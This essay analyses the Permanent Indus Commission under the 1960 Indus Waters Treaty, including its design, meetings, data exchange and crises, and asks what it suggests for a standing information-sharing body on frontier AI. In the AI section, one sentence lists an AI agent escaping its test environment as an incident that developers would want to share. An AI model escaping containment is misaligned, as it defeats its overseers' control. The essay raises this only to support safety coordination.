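# Do standing bilateral commissions survive crises? The Permanent Indus Commission and a possible body for frontier AI

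## What a standing commission is and what it means for one to survive

The Permanent Indus Commission implements the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, under which India and Pakistan share the rivers of the Indus basin. Each country appoints one Commissioner, and the two must meet at least once a year, exchange data on the rivers and report jointly to their governments. Writers on diplomacy often cite the commission as evidence that a narrow technical channel between hostile states can survive their wars. That makes it a natural model for a similar channel for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and rival companies may one day have to warn each other of an accident while they are barely talking.

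The Commission has not met for more than four years. The Commissioners met 118 times between 1960 and 2022, or nearly twice a year, by the count of the Indian magazine Frontline. The last meeting was in New Delhi on 30 and 31 May 2022, and both sides hoped to meet again "at an early date", according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *118th Meeting of the Pakistan-India Permanent Indus Commission, New Delhi India* (2022). Since April 2025 India has held the whole treaty in "abeyance", its word for the suspension. Whether the Commission survived its crises therefore depends on what counts as survival and on which kind of crisis is meant.

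### The Indus basin

The Indus rises in Tibet, and its river system runs through India and the disputed region of Kashmir into Pakistan. Sarfraz (2013), in *Revisiting the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty*, puts 52% of the basin's area in Pakistan and 34% in India, with the rest in China, Afghanistan and Nepal. The partition of British India in 1947 cut the irrigation system in two. The headworks (the gates that divert river water into a canal) of two major canals were in India, while the fields the canals watered were in Pakistan. In April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab shut off the water to these canals, and restored it only after five weeks, when Pakistan agreed to attend a conference.

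Direct talks had stalled by 1951. Eugene Black, then president of the World Bank, offered to mediate, and the first meetings opened in Washington on 6 May 1952, according to the Bank's history of its mediation work. Eight years of very technical negotiation followed. On 19 September 1960, Jawaharlal Nehru for India, Ayub Khan for Pakistan and William Iliff for the Bank signed the treaty in Karachi.

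The negotiators divided the rivers between the two countries rather than managing them jointly. India received the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab), and each country kept certain uses of the other's rivers, according to a World Bank fact sheet (2018). The most contentious of these uses is India's right to build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, within limits on their design. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) puts Pakistan's share at roughly 80 per cent of the basin's water. More than 300 million people now depend on the basin, according to *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (Chatham House, 2026).

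India's upstream position matters most for the Commission. The western rivers cross territory that India controls before they reach Pakistan, so India can build on them and Pakistan bears the effects. India also sees floods coming before Pakistan does. Much of the Commission's business follows from this imbalance, because Pakistan generally needs information that India has, and India needs Pakistan to stop objecting to its dams.

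### How a standing commission differs from other channels

A standing commission has permanent posts and a fixed duty to meet, so it exists between crises and nobody has to decide to convene it during a dispute. A summit requires that decision, and leaders attend when they expect to gain something and sometimes cancel to show displeasure. A hotline, such as the teletype link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, is also permanent, but neither side has to send the other anything over it between crises. The people at each end may have no shared work until they need it.

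Courts get involved only after a disagreement has become entrenched, and outsiders then decide it. The Indus treaty provides two outside bodies for matters the Commissioners cannot settle: a Neutral Expert for technical differences and a Court of Arbitration for disputes. Both are appointed anew for each case, and the process is slow. The first Court of Arbitration took about three years to reach its 2013 decision. Pakistan asked for another in 2016, over two Indian power plants, but the World Bank appointed its chairman only in October 2022, after a long attempt to get the two governments to agree on a procedure.

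A court's great advantage over a commission, though, is that it can proceed when a party stays away. The present Court of Arbitration, whose five members come from the United States, Belgium, Jordan and Australia, held a three-day hearing in April 2026. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) reports that India did not appear. The court went on to rule anyway. A two-member commission cannot meet or decide anything when one member is absent.

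Each Indus Commissioner answers to one government, and the two settle matters only by agreement. Many regulators are also called commissions, but a regulator can inspect the premises of those it regulates or fine them, and the Indus Commissioners have no such authority over each other. This makes a body like theirs easy for two suspicious governments to accept, and easy for either to stop.

### Four measures of survival

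People who praise the Indus arrangement tend to conflate the treaty with the Commission. Chatham House credits the treaty with surviving three wars. (Ranjan, in *The Indus Waters Treaty*, lists four wars between India and Pakistan, in 1947–48, 1965, 1971 and 1999, but the first predates the treaty.) Sarfraz makes the stronger claim that the Commission continued to meet during the wars of 1965 and 1971, but cites no source. These are different achievements, because a treaty survives a war as long as neither side ends it, which requires no action, while a commission survives only if particular people keep doing its work.

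It helps to separate four measures:

- The body is still in force: the agreement that created it still binds the parties.
- It still meets, as often as the agreement demands.
- Its data still flow. The clearest case is scheduled exchange, meaning data that each side must send by a fixed date without being asked. India and Pakistan, for example, owe each other their river-flow readings within three months of taking them, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources' *Brief Provisions of Indus Waters Treaty 1960*.
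- It still settles questions, so that disagreements end inside the body and do not simply pile up or go to outsiders.

A commission can survive a crisis in law yet stop doing its work. Suppose two countries share a lake, and a treaty gives them a fisheries commission with one member each. The members must meet every spring, exchange catch figures every quarter and deal with complaints about nets. The countries then quarrel over trade. One member retires, and the government leaves the post empty. Neither country renounces the treaty, so the commission still legally exists ten years later. But the spring meetings have stopped, the catch figures ended when the clerk who compiled them moved to another ministry, and nobody has dealt with a complaint about mesh sizes.

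The Indus Commission was in a milder version of this condition well before the suspension. Between May 2022 and April 2025, neither government denied that the treaty was in force. India even sent Pakistan formal notices in 2023 and 2024 asking to modify it (Ali 2026, *Beyond abeyance*), which would make little sense if India regarded the treaty as dead. Yet the Commissioners held no annual meeting in those nearly three years, so the suspension cannot be what first stopped the meetings.

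Even the last meeting gave mixed results, at least in the Pakistani account. The Commissioners met and had their annual report to sign, so the Commission satisfied the second measure and would have looked healthy to anyone who checked only whether it was meeting. But Pakistan asked India for advance information on flood flows, which India had provided from 1989 until 2018. India also put off its answer to Pakistan's outstanding objections to Indian dams until the next meeting, which has never taken place.

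Data sharing is hard to measure. Chatham House's *Urgent mediation to save the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) cites reports that India provided more than 5,000 pages of flood, drought and glacier data between 2010 and 2020, but one cannot tell from a page count whether a flood warning arrived before the flood. It also matters which data a side has to send. India's Ministry of Water Resources describes its summer flood data as a gesture of goodwill, open to review each year, while Pakistan's foreign ministry treats advance flood information as a treaty requirement. Data sharing that one side regards as a favour is likely to be among the first things to stop in a crisis.

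Even the first measure can be unclear. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) explains that on 31 August 2026 the Court of Arbitration held unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force and that India's abeyance has no legal effect. The court seems to have the stronger legal argument, since the treaty has no provision for suspension by one side. But India rejects both the ruling and the court, and its Commissioner will not call meetings while the government regards the treaty as suspended.

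### Three kinds of crisis

Some crises concern the body's own subject. The dispute over the two power plants behind the present litigation, Kishenganga (330 megawatts) and Ratle (850 megawatts), is largely about how much water each plant may hold back. The Commission was designed for this kind of dispute. The Commissioners can exchange drawings and argue about figures, and if they fail to agree, the treaty provides a next step. They failed to agree on these plants, and Pakistan went to the World Bank.

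Other crises begin elsewhere and spill over through linkage, in which one side stops cooperating in one field to press the other over an unrelated dispute. In April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, the Indian cabinet's security committee put the treaty in abeyance "until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border ..." (quoted in Business Standard's *The river in between*, 2026). Pakistan denies any part in the attack. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, called abeyance "one more lever" in an interview for Krishnan's *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (2026).

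None of the three wars after 1960 was about water, and a war over something else affects a river commission only if a government decides to use the commission as leverage. The treaty's survival through those wars might therefore show that the Commission was robust, or only that neither government tried to use it that way. The second reading seems at least as plausible, because a body without authority over its members could do little to resist.

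One party may also come to want different terms, even without an incident. India's reasons, as ThePrint lists them from the court's award, include population change, rising energy needs, better dam technology and climate change, all of which build up over decades. The treaty changes only if both governments agree to a new one, and the court found that neither has a duty to negotiate. If one party dislikes the terms and the other is content with them, the first can put up with them or stop cooperating.

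Discontent of this kind is hard to recognise from outside because it can look like either of the other two. A government may express it as a series of technical objections, or use an unrelated outrage as the occasion to act on it. India's suspension probably involves both linkage and discontent. Bisaria also told Krishnan that the treaty "will not be revived in its present form". If terrorism were India's only grievance, one would expect the old treaty to return once Pakistan had met India's condition.

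### Frontier AI and the place of companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies close behind them include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run tests.

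The case for regularly exchanging information about AI is similar to the case for exchanging river data. An upstream gauge shows a flood before the water reaches the country below, and a developer may find a dangerous ability in its own model months before anyone else's model has it. Governments would want to know in time to prepare. Rival firms would want to know about incidents, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent escaping its test environment, because their own systems may have the same weakness. Regular exchange also helps because someone who has read the other side's ordinary results for years can more easily tell a false alarm from a real one, and already knows whom to call.

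Companies and governments have real reasons to withhold information. Test results can reveal how far a company has got, and some would help an attacker. Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other, and governments do not like to show a hostile state what they know.

A body for frontier AI would differ from the Indus commission mainly in its membership, because it would have to include companies as well as states. Companies hold most of the information, but they cannot sign treaties, so even the first measure, being in force, would need another legal basis, such as a contract or a domestic law. Companies are also less permanent than states. India and Pakistan will still be neighbours in fifty years, whereas xAI did not exist before 2023, and a company with a seat today could fall behind or merge with another within a few years. Including companies would also create more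 opportunities for linkage to other disputes. One government could forbid its developers to share test results in order to press another government over trade, and a developer could withhold its own results while fighting its home government over a new law.

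## How the Permanent Indus Commission is designed

The World Bank originally proposed a much stronger body. In June 1957, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025), the Bank suggested a commission that would decide disputed questions, divide the cost of new works between the two countries and supervise the transition to the new division of the rivers. Each government would have agreed to accept its decisions as binding. The treaty India and Pakistan signed three years later kept the commission but dropped the binding decisions.

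The treaty has twelve articles and eight annexures, and the annexures hold most of the technical rules. Article VIII creates the Commission. Articles VI and VII govern the information that passes through it, and Article IX sets out how a matter can go to an outside decision-maker when the Commissioners fail to agree.

### Two permanent posts

Article VIII requires each country to create a permanent post of Commissioner for Indus Waters and to fill it whenever it falls vacant, but sets no deadline for doing so. The Commissioner should "ordinarily" be a high-ranking engineer who knows hydrology and water use. A government could therefore appoint a diplomat, but the drafters presumably expected two engineers to discuss gates and flows more easily than two diplomats would.

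Each Commissioner represents their government on all matters arising from the treaty and is the regular channel for data and formal notices. The same two offices handle both routine readings and complaints, so an official in Islamabad who is worried about an Indian dam already knows whom to contact in New Delhi.

Either government may, however, take a question away from the Commissioners and raise it directly with the other government. The two governments settled the design of India's Salal hydroelectric plant this way in 1978, after the Commissioners had discussed it at length. Ministers can make bargains that the Commissioners, as engineers, have no authority to make, so bypassing them isn't necessarily bad, but it means the Commissioners may lose a question just as it becomes important.

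Each government also decides its own Commissioner's status and duties. If a government told its Commissioner to stop answering letters, it might breach the treaty, but the Commissioner would have no separate duty to refuse.

Each government grants the other's visiting Commissioner the immunities that member states' representatives have at the United Nations, including immunity from arrest while on official business. The stated aim is to safeguard "the independent exercise of their functions", which here means independence from the host country, not from the Commissioner's own government.

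Each government pays for its own Commissioner and ordinary staff, so neither India nor Pakistan can close the other's office by refusing to pay. International bodies with a common budget, by contrast, can run short when a member withholds its contribution.

### Meetings, reports and tours

The Commission meets every year, alternating between India and Pakistan, in November unless the Commissioners agree on another month. It must also meet whenever either Commissioner asks. On paper this is a strong right, since neither side needs to show that the matter is urgent, but the treaty sets no deadline for the other Commissioner to respond. A meeting abroad also depends on the host government's cooperation on matters such as visas, which the Commissioners had to discuss at their early meetings.

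Before 1 June each year, the Commission must submit a report to both governments on its work in the year to 31 March. Because they submit a single report, the two Commissioners must agree on an account of what they did, even if they agree on little else. They can do much of this by post. In slides for the court, Shah (2024), Pakistan's Commissioner, listed a draft annual report sent to India on 29 May 2024 and a letter from the Indian Commissioner dated 31 May. The Commission had not met for two years by then, but the deadline apparently still prompted some correspondence.

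The Commissioners must also make a general tour of the rivers every five years, and a special tour of a particular site "promptly" when either of them asks. Each may bring two advisers. The tours are meant to establish facts, such as whether the gates of a half-built dam are where the drawings show them. As with meetings, the treaty does not define "promptly", and the visiting Commissioner can't reach a site unless the host country provides access.

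The Commission sets its own procedures, so it could change how it toured the rivers without a new agreement between the governments. In 1962 the Commissioners agreed to cover only some areas on a general tour, because narrow and dangerous paths made the far reaches of the rivers hard to visit. They also adopted a practice of touring at least one river a year, to cover them all within five years.

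The Commissioners have less freedom to take on new subjects. The two governments can jointly ask the Commission to study any problem in developing the rivers. If only one government asks, the other country's Commissioner must get permission from their own government before starting work.

### River data and flood warnings

Article VI sets up the scheduled exchange. Each country owes the other five sets of daily figures:

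- the level and flow of the rivers at all observation sites
- water taken into reservoirs or released from them
- withdrawals at the heads of government canals
- water let out of those canals through escapes
- deliveries from link canals, which carry water from one river to another

Each side sends these figures monthly, as soon as it has collected and tabulated them, and no later than three months after the end of the month they cover. A reading taken on 1 June can therefore arrive on 30 September without breaching the treaty. Data this old are useful for checking how much water each side has used over a season, but they arrive too late to warn anyone of a flood.

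The treaty provides for faster data in two ways. Either country can request any Article VI figures it considers necessary for operations, as often as daily, and pays the transmission cost if it wants them by telegram, telephone or wireless. Article IV(8) also obliges each country to share, "as far in advance as practicable", any information it has about flood flows and extraordinary reservoir releases that may affect the other.

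Article IV(8) bears on the disagreement over whether India's flood data are a favour or a duty. Pakistan seems to be right that India has some duty to warn, because the clause isn't optional. But the clause specifies no dates or gauges, whereas the arrangement that India's Ministry of Water Resources describes provides data from 1 July to 10 October every year. India could probably end that arrangement and still claim to comply, provided it sent a warning when it saw a flood coming. This would be a much worse service for Pakistan, which could no longer tell whether the lack of a message meant that the river was normal or that India had failed to report a flood.

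### A planned dam, from notice to court

Under Article VII(2), a country planning a new engineering work that would interfere with the rivers must notify the other country if it thinks the work would materially affect that country. If it thinks the effect would be immaterial, it need only supply data on request. The country planning the work therefore makes the first judgement about whether the effect on its neighbour is material.

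The rules for hydroelectric plants on the western rivers leave India less discretion. Except for very small plants, which have separate rules, Annexure D requires India to send Pakistan specified information, including the plant's location, the river's hydrology and the dam's design, at least six months before construction in the river begins. Pakistan then has three months to object in writing. If it does not, the treaty treats it as having no objection.

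Six months is very little time for a large dam. Shah testified to the court that by the time Pakistan receives the information, the design is far advanced and work outside the river has often begun. India took no part in the case, so the court did not hear its answer. The court nevertheless held in 2025 that six months is only a minimum, and that India must give notice early enough to be able to change the design if Pakistan's concerns are valid. It also put the burden on India to show that a design complies. This seems a sensible reading of the treaty's purpose, but it is much harder to check whether notice came early enough than whether it met a fixed deadline.

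If Pakistan objects, the matter goes through up to four stages under Article IX. The treaty calls it a "question" while the Commissioners are examining it, a "difference" if they fail to agree, and a "dispute" if it is to go to negotiators or a court.

| Stage | Who handles it | How it starts | What one side can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The two Commissioners | Either side raises it | Raise it, but not resolve it |
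| Difference | A Neutral Expert | Either Commissioner asks, if the matter is on a list of technical subjects in Annexure F | Start the process |
| Dispute, in negotiation | Negotiators named by the governments, with mediators if both agree | One government invites the other to talks | Issue the invitation |
| Dispute, in arbitration | A Court of Arbitration | Both governments agree, or one asks after talks have begun or after a month of undue delay | Start the process |

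The Neutral Expert can also move a difference to the later stages by deciding that it should be treated as a dispute. Before the negotiations, either Commissioner can require the Commission to report to the governments on what it has agreed, what remains in dispute and each Commissioner's reasons. If the report takes too long, a government can go ahead without it.

The drafters evidently worried about stalling. The later stages deal with it fairly well, but the first does so less well because Article IX sets no time limit for the Commissioners to examine a question. None of the twelve articles requires India to stop building in the meantime, so delay will usually favour the side that is building.

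The dispute over the Ratle plant on the Chenab, one of the two plants in the present litigation, has gone through most of this process. Pakistan raised it in the Commission in 2012, and the two governments held talks in New Delhi in July 2015, according to Dawn's *Hague court rules against India in row over dams*. On 19 August 2016 Pakistan requested a Court of Arbitration. On 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint a Neutral Expert to consider the same plants.

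Article IX of the treaty rules out negotiation and arbitration over a difference while a Neutral Expert is dealing with it. But the treaty has no rule for when one government asks for a court and the other then asks for an expert.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty*, India argued that Article IX is a graded procedure and that Pakistan had to exhaust the early stages before it could go to court on its own. Pratap (2026) reports that, in India's view, a difference becomes a dispute only when a Neutral Expert says so, unless both Commissioners agree otherwise. The wording gives this some support, because Article IX sends a difference towards a court if it "does not come within" the paragraph on Neutral Experts, and dam design looks like a typical subject for an engineer.

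Pakistan replied that India had misread the article. The disagreement is over whether a technical difference must go to the Neutral Expert because of its subject, or only once a Commissioner has asked for an expert. The court took the second view. It held unanimously in 2023 that Pakistan had started the case properly and that India's later request did not remove the court's authority. This reading fits the words "at the request of either Commissioner" better, but it seems to give an advantage to whichever government files first, and it does not prevent two bodies from examining the same dam.

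The World Bank paused both requests in December 2016. When it later made the appointments, it said in a statement carried by The Tribune that it still shared the parties' concern that running the two processes at once "poses practical and legal challenges". The court has since tried to limit the conflict by holding that a Neutral Expert's decision on a particular plant binds both countries and any court, while a court's interpretation of the treaty also binds later experts and courts. When an expert and a court are handling related matters, each must take account of the other's binding decisions.

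The treaty gives the court seven seats. Each country fills two, and outside institutions, such as the World Bank and the UN Secretary-General, help select the other three, according to Dawn. India filled its seats in the earlier Kishenganga arbitration even though it objected to the court's competence. It left them empty this time, so the present court has five members.

The process has been extremely slow. On 15 May 2026 the court issued a further award, on how much water a plant may hold back to match changes in demand for power (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026). Ten days later the Neutral Expert was still setting terms for modelling specialists (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists*, 2026). Pakistan had first raised Ratle fourteen years earlier. Article IX makes it hard for one government to block an outside decision, but it does little to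 ensure that the decision comes while the design can still change.

### Leaving, changing and citing the treaty

The Indus treaty has no expiry date and no clause that lets either country withdraw by giving notice. Many treaties have such a clause, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a state can leave on three months' notice. Under Article XII, the Indus treaty stays in force until the two governments end it by another ratified treaty, and they can modify it only in the same way.

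This strongly protects the Commission's legal existence. A change of government in either country cannot lawfully end it, and neither side can bargain by threatening to give notice. But the same article gives each government a veto over every amendment, however much the rivers or the technology have changed since 1960. A withdrawal clause with a long notice period would have given a discontented government a lawful way to leave. This might have made the treaty harder to ignore, though also easier to end, and Pakistan, as the downstream country, would have had good reason to refuse such a clause.

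The Commissioners can make only minor adjustments to the treaty. In the 1960s they agreed on several amendments to the transitional rules, which governed India's water deliveries while Pakistan built replacement canals. They cannot amend the main articles in this way.

Article XI confines the treaty to the use of the waters and matters incidental to it, and each side agrees not to invoke the treaty in support of its other claims. A Pakistani engineer can therefore inspect a dam in Indian-administered Kashmir without either country conceding anything about who owns the land.

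Article XI(2) bars India and Pakistan from construing anything in the treaty as establishing a general principle of law or a precedent. Each country shares rivers with other neighbours, and neither would have wanted its concessions quoted in negotiations with them. Others can still copy the Commission's design, for AI or anything else, but they can cite the treaty at most as a practical example, not as a legal authority.

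### What the design leaves out

The Commission has no joint secretariat. Each Commissioner has a national office, but no one is employed to serve the Commission itself, for example by keeping a common archive or proposing meeting dates when the Commissioners have stopped doing so. The Commission also has no chair, and because it has two members and no casting vote, every disagreement is a deadlock. The World Bank cannot convene meetings, because Article VIII gives it no role and it signed the treaty only for specified purposes, which concern finance, the transition and the outside settlement of disputes.

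The treaty also contains no penalty for a missed meeting. Pakistan could argue that India's failure to attend is a breach, but Article IX requires the Commission to examine any alleged breach first, so a complaint that the Commission isn't meeting would have to go to the Commission. Pakistan could then ask a court for a ruling, probably some years later. Pakistan has not put its complaints about information-sharing before the present court as a dispute, and the court made no finding on whether either side had complied.

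The annual report goes to the two governments, and the treaty neither requires nor forbids them to publish it. The Commission's other records do not seem to be generally available either. The Permanent Court of Arbitration reports that the court had to ask Pakistan for historical evidence of how the Commission had worked. The minutes cited in the court's award are mostly exhibits that Pakistan filed. Confidentiality probably helps the Commissioners speak freely and give way without embarrassment. It also means that few people outside the two governments can notice when a report is late or a tour has lapsed, and that much of what outsiders now know about the Commission comes from one side's files.

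The drafters considered linkage mainly where money was involved. India owed a fixed contribution of about £62 million towards Pakistan's replacement canals, payable in ten annual instalments, and Article V prohibited it from deducting its other financial claims against Pakistan from these payments. No clause requires as explicitly that the meetings, tours and data continue regardless of other quarrels. A country could still have suspended them despite such a clause, but linkage would have been harder to present as a legitimate response.

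The treaty mentions war only in Article X, which allowed Pakistan to ask for consultations on changing the treaty if large-scale international hostilities prevented it from importing materials for its canals and dams. Pakistan could use the clause only until 31 March 1965, some months before that year's war with India. The treaty has no instructions for the Commissioners if India and Pakistan are fighting each other.

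## The Commission's record in wars and crises, 1960 to 2022

The Commission is known to have met during only one of the three wars through which it is said to have kept meeting. The Commissioners met in late May 1999, while Indian and Pakistani soldiers were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir. No available minutes show a meeting during the wars of 1965 or 1971, and the known dates don't rule out that the Commissioners waited until each war was over.

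Most of these dates come from minutes that the Court of Arbitration cited in its award of August 2025. The court was mainly interested in dams, and its award leaves out the dates of many of the 118 meetings, so a missing date is not evidence that the Commissioners failed to meet.

### The wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999

The Commission was very busy just before the 1965 war, meeting four times between January and early June for seven days each time. Much of its work concerned India's transitional water deliveries. Full-scale fighting lasted from 6 to 23 September. The next meeting with a known date, the 21st, began on 28 September 1966, and the 19th and 20th took place in the sixteen months between the June meeting and that one. A Commissioner and two advisers are unlikely to have crossed the Punjab front during the fighting, so both meetings probably took place before or after it, but this is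 a guess.

The evidence on money and water is better. India paid its sixth annual instalment towards Pakistan's canals, about £6.2 million, which fell due on 1 November 1965, less than six weeks after the ceasefire. K. L. Rao, the irrigation minister, defended the payment on 10 November in the Lok Sabha (1965), the lower house of India's parliament. One member moved to suspend both the payments and the water supply, and another wanted India to keep the money until Pakistan released some Indian ships.

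Rao appealed mostly to India's own interests. The World Bank ran the fund that received India's payments, and India, which borrowed from the Bank, did not want to become a defaulter. India also paid only about 80 million rupees a year, while the Bank was spending 600 to 700 million on the works, so withholding India's share would not have stopped them. Above all, India was more than halfway through a ten-year transition that would give it full control of the eastern rivers. Since partition, it had nearly doubled the area it irrigated from them, to 7.8 million acres, and it was aiming for 12 million. Rao warned that if India broke the treaty, Pakistan could go to arbitration and try to return to the position of 1947.

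India had two points for delivering water to Pakistan, Ferozepur on the Sutlej and the Central Bari Doab channels, which draw on the Ravi. At Ferozepur it kept releasing a fixed percentage of the flow, although Rao's opening speech gave no daily figures for September. It released nothing into the Central Bari Doab channels. Pakistan had to order that water in advance and, according to Rao, had not done so, and the Indian districts of Amritsar and Gurdaspur benefited instead.

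The two foreign ministries then argued about the Ravi water. India replied to a Pakistani note in January 1966, and Singh (1966), its acting representative at the United Nations, had the reply circulated to the Security Council. India pointed out that Pakistan's channels were entitled to water only from 21 September to 10 April. The season had therefore opened two days before the ceasefire, and nearly all of Pakistan's water loss came after the fighting had stopped.

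Pakistan did not raise the matter with the Commission as a formal question until the 21st meeting, a year after the war. At the same meeting it questioned what river data India had to supply. That disagreement went back to at least 1963, so it does not show that the war interrupted the monthly figures. The award does not record whether those figures continued.

The gap around the 1971 war, which lasted from 3 to 16 December, is longer. The 35th meeting ended on 19 May 1971, and the next one with a known date, the 39th, began on 25 July 1974. Three meetings took place in between, enough for one a year, but their dates are unknown.

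Letters fill part of the gap. Pakistan's Commissioner wrote to India about a small hydroelectric plant on 20 August 1971, and India's Commissioner wrote about another on 8 September. Pakistan's Commissioner seems to have numbered letters in sequence, so those listed in the Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 14* (2024) give a rough measure of later correspondence. The numbers rose by about 16 a month in the two years before August 1971 and by about 14 a month in the five years after it. This suggests that the correspondence recovered, though a five-year average could hide a silence of several months.

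India had much less to withhold in 1971 than in 1965. Its last payment under the treaty had fallen due in November 1969, and its transitional water deliveries had ended on 31 March 1970. The next day it gained unrestricted use of the eastern rivers, as a minister told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, *Reported free gift of two million acre-feet of water annually to Pakistan*, 1970). Its remaining obligations were mainly to exchange data and to leave the western rivers largely alone.

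The years after the 1971 war are better evidence of the Commission's resilience. India and Pakistan broke off diplomatic relations in December 1971 and did not restore them until July 1976. While relations were broken, the Commissioners met twice in 1974, toured the rivers that September, and met twice more in the spring of 1976.

The 83rd meeting, on 25 to 28 May 1999, is the only one that clearly took place during a war. India began air strikes at Kargil on its second day. The Commissioners discussed Indian dams on the western rivers in general terms, and Pakistan asked for a separate meeting about the Baglihar plant on the Chenab. But Kargil was a limited war in one stretch of mountains, and both countries kept their diplomatic missions open. A meeting during the war of September 1965 would have been much stronger evidence that the Commission could keep working through a crisis.

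The Commissioners probably met during the Kargil fighting because they usually met at that time of year. In at least a dozen years they met in the last days of May rather than in November, presumably because their annual report was due on 1 June.

### The count of meetings and the gaps

The table lists the meetings that matter most for judging the Commission's record. The numbers for 2017 and 2018 follow from the totals before and after them.

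| Meeting | Dates | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 28–30 March 1961 | Six months after the treaty was signed |
| 18th | 28 May–3 June 1965 | Last known date before the September war |
| 21st | 28 September–4 October 1966 | First known date after that war |
| 35th | 12–19 May 1971 | Last known date before the December war |
| 39th | 25–28 July 1974 | First known date after that war |
| 83rd | 25–28 May 1999 | During the Kargil war |
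| 87th | 28 May–1 June 2002 | Both armies mobilised along the border |
| 92nd | 27–29 November 2004 | Seven weeks before Pakistan asked for a Neutral Expert on Baglihar |
| 112th | Before 26 September 2016 | India suspended meetings on that date |
| 113th | March 2017 | Meetings resumed |
| 115th | August 2018 | Followed by a gap of two years and seven months |
| 116th | 23–24 March 2021 | First meeting after the gap |
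| 117th | 1–3 March 2022 | Nearly a year after the 116th |
| 118th | 30–31 May 2022 | The most recent meeting |

The Commissioners met less often over time, though the overall average was nearly two meetings a year. They had met 35 times by May 1971, largely because the transition needed so much supervision. Over the next 51 years they met 83 times, or about 1.6 times a year, and in most years of the 1990s they met only once, the treaty's minimum. They had met 112 times by September 2016, according to Dialogue Earth's *India suspends Indus commissioners' meetings* (2016), which leaves six meetings for the following five years and eight months, barely more than one a year.

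The meetings also became much shorter. Shah, Pakistan's Commissioner, testified that since 2018 the Commission had met only once a year, for no more than two days, including time to write up and sign the minutes. This is slightly wrong, because the Commissioners met twice in 2022 and one of those meetings lasted three days, according to the Pakistani Press Information Department's *117th Meeting of the India-Pakistan Permanent Indus Commission* (2022). But he seems right about the trend, since the three meetings of 2021 and 2022 lasted seven days in all, as long as a single meeting in 1965.

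The Commission held no meetings in calendar years 2019 and 2020, but whether it broke its annual minimum depends partly on how one counts a year. Its reporting year ends on 31 March, and its meetings in March 2017, March 2021 and March 2022 each fell in the last month. Counted this way, the Commission missed only the reporting year from April 2019 to March 2020 during the long gap. The timing suggests that the two governments, or at least India, were by then aiming only to meet the minimum.

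Inspection tours also became less frequent. The Commissioners had completed 83 tours by August 1988, or about three a year, but only 32 more by June 2013. Shah testified that there had been none since a tour of the Chenab basin in 2019.

### Four crises after Kargil

Gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, and India and Pakistan massed troops along their border for most of the following year. The Commission held its 87th meeting in New Delhi at the height of this standoff. *Meeting of Indus Water Commission* (2002), an Indian government answer in the Lok Sabha, reports that the Commissioners completed their annual report. India also agreed to consider two tours and a further meeting in Pakistan within three months, to try to settle the Baglihar dispute. The Commission next met eight months later, in February 2003. The standoff didn't stop the yearly meeting, but it may have delayed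 the extra one on Baglihar, the most contentious subject.

The evidence is thinner for the crisis that followed the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, in which gunmen killed more than 160 people. The Commission held twenty meetings between the end of 2004 and September 2016, enough for at least one a year, but the court's general history of the Commission doesn't give their dates. The Commissioners also made tours in 2011 and 2013. The meetings probably continued much as before, but we cannot confirm this without their dates.

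In September 2016 India suspended the Commissioners' meetings indefinitely but left the treaty in force. This was the first time on record that the Indian government had acted directly against the Commission. Gunmen had killed 18 soldiers at an army base at Uri, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 26 September Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a meeting on the treaty and told officials that "blood and water cannot flow together". An official told Dialogue Earth that the suspension would last "till Pakistan stops exporting terror to India".

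India's Commissioner returned to talks within six months. NDTV's *India To Resume Indus Water Talks With Pakistan This Month* opened with the words "its point made", and there is no sign that India thought Pakistan had met the condition. The return suggests that India meant the suspension mainly as a signal. The talks also resumed just before the end of the reporting year, so India could say that it had met the annual minimum.

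The next interruption lasted much longer, although India never announced a suspension. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. According to Vater (2021), in *The Indus Waters Treaty: Prospects for India-Pakistan Peace*, the sharp downturn in relations led to the postponement of an Indian visit to Pakistan for the Commission that year. The pandemic then prevented a meeting in 2020, according to India's foreign ministry, quoted in The Quint's *Indus Waters Meet With Pakistan Held in 'Cordial Manner'*. The pandemic can account for perhaps a year of the gap, but the Commission had already gone about a year and a half without meeting before the pandemic began.

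Politics, rather than an engineering timetable, probably also decided when the meetings resumed. The 116th meeting took place less than a month after the two armies renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir, and a week after Pakistan's army chief called on both countries to "bury the past".

### The flood warnings that stopped in 2018

The Commissioners discussed wireless stations for flood warnings at their early meetings in the 1960s, but a regular arrangement for warnings came later. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates it from 1989 to 2018. If those dates are right, the arrangement lasted through the Kargil war, the standoff of 2001–02, the Mumbai attacks and the suspension of meetings after the Uri attack.

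At the 2002 meeting, Pakistan asked India to send flood data for that year's monsoon and offered to reimburse the costs for both 2001 and 2002. India agreed only to consider this, so with the monsoon a month away, Pakistan still had no firm promise of flood warnings.

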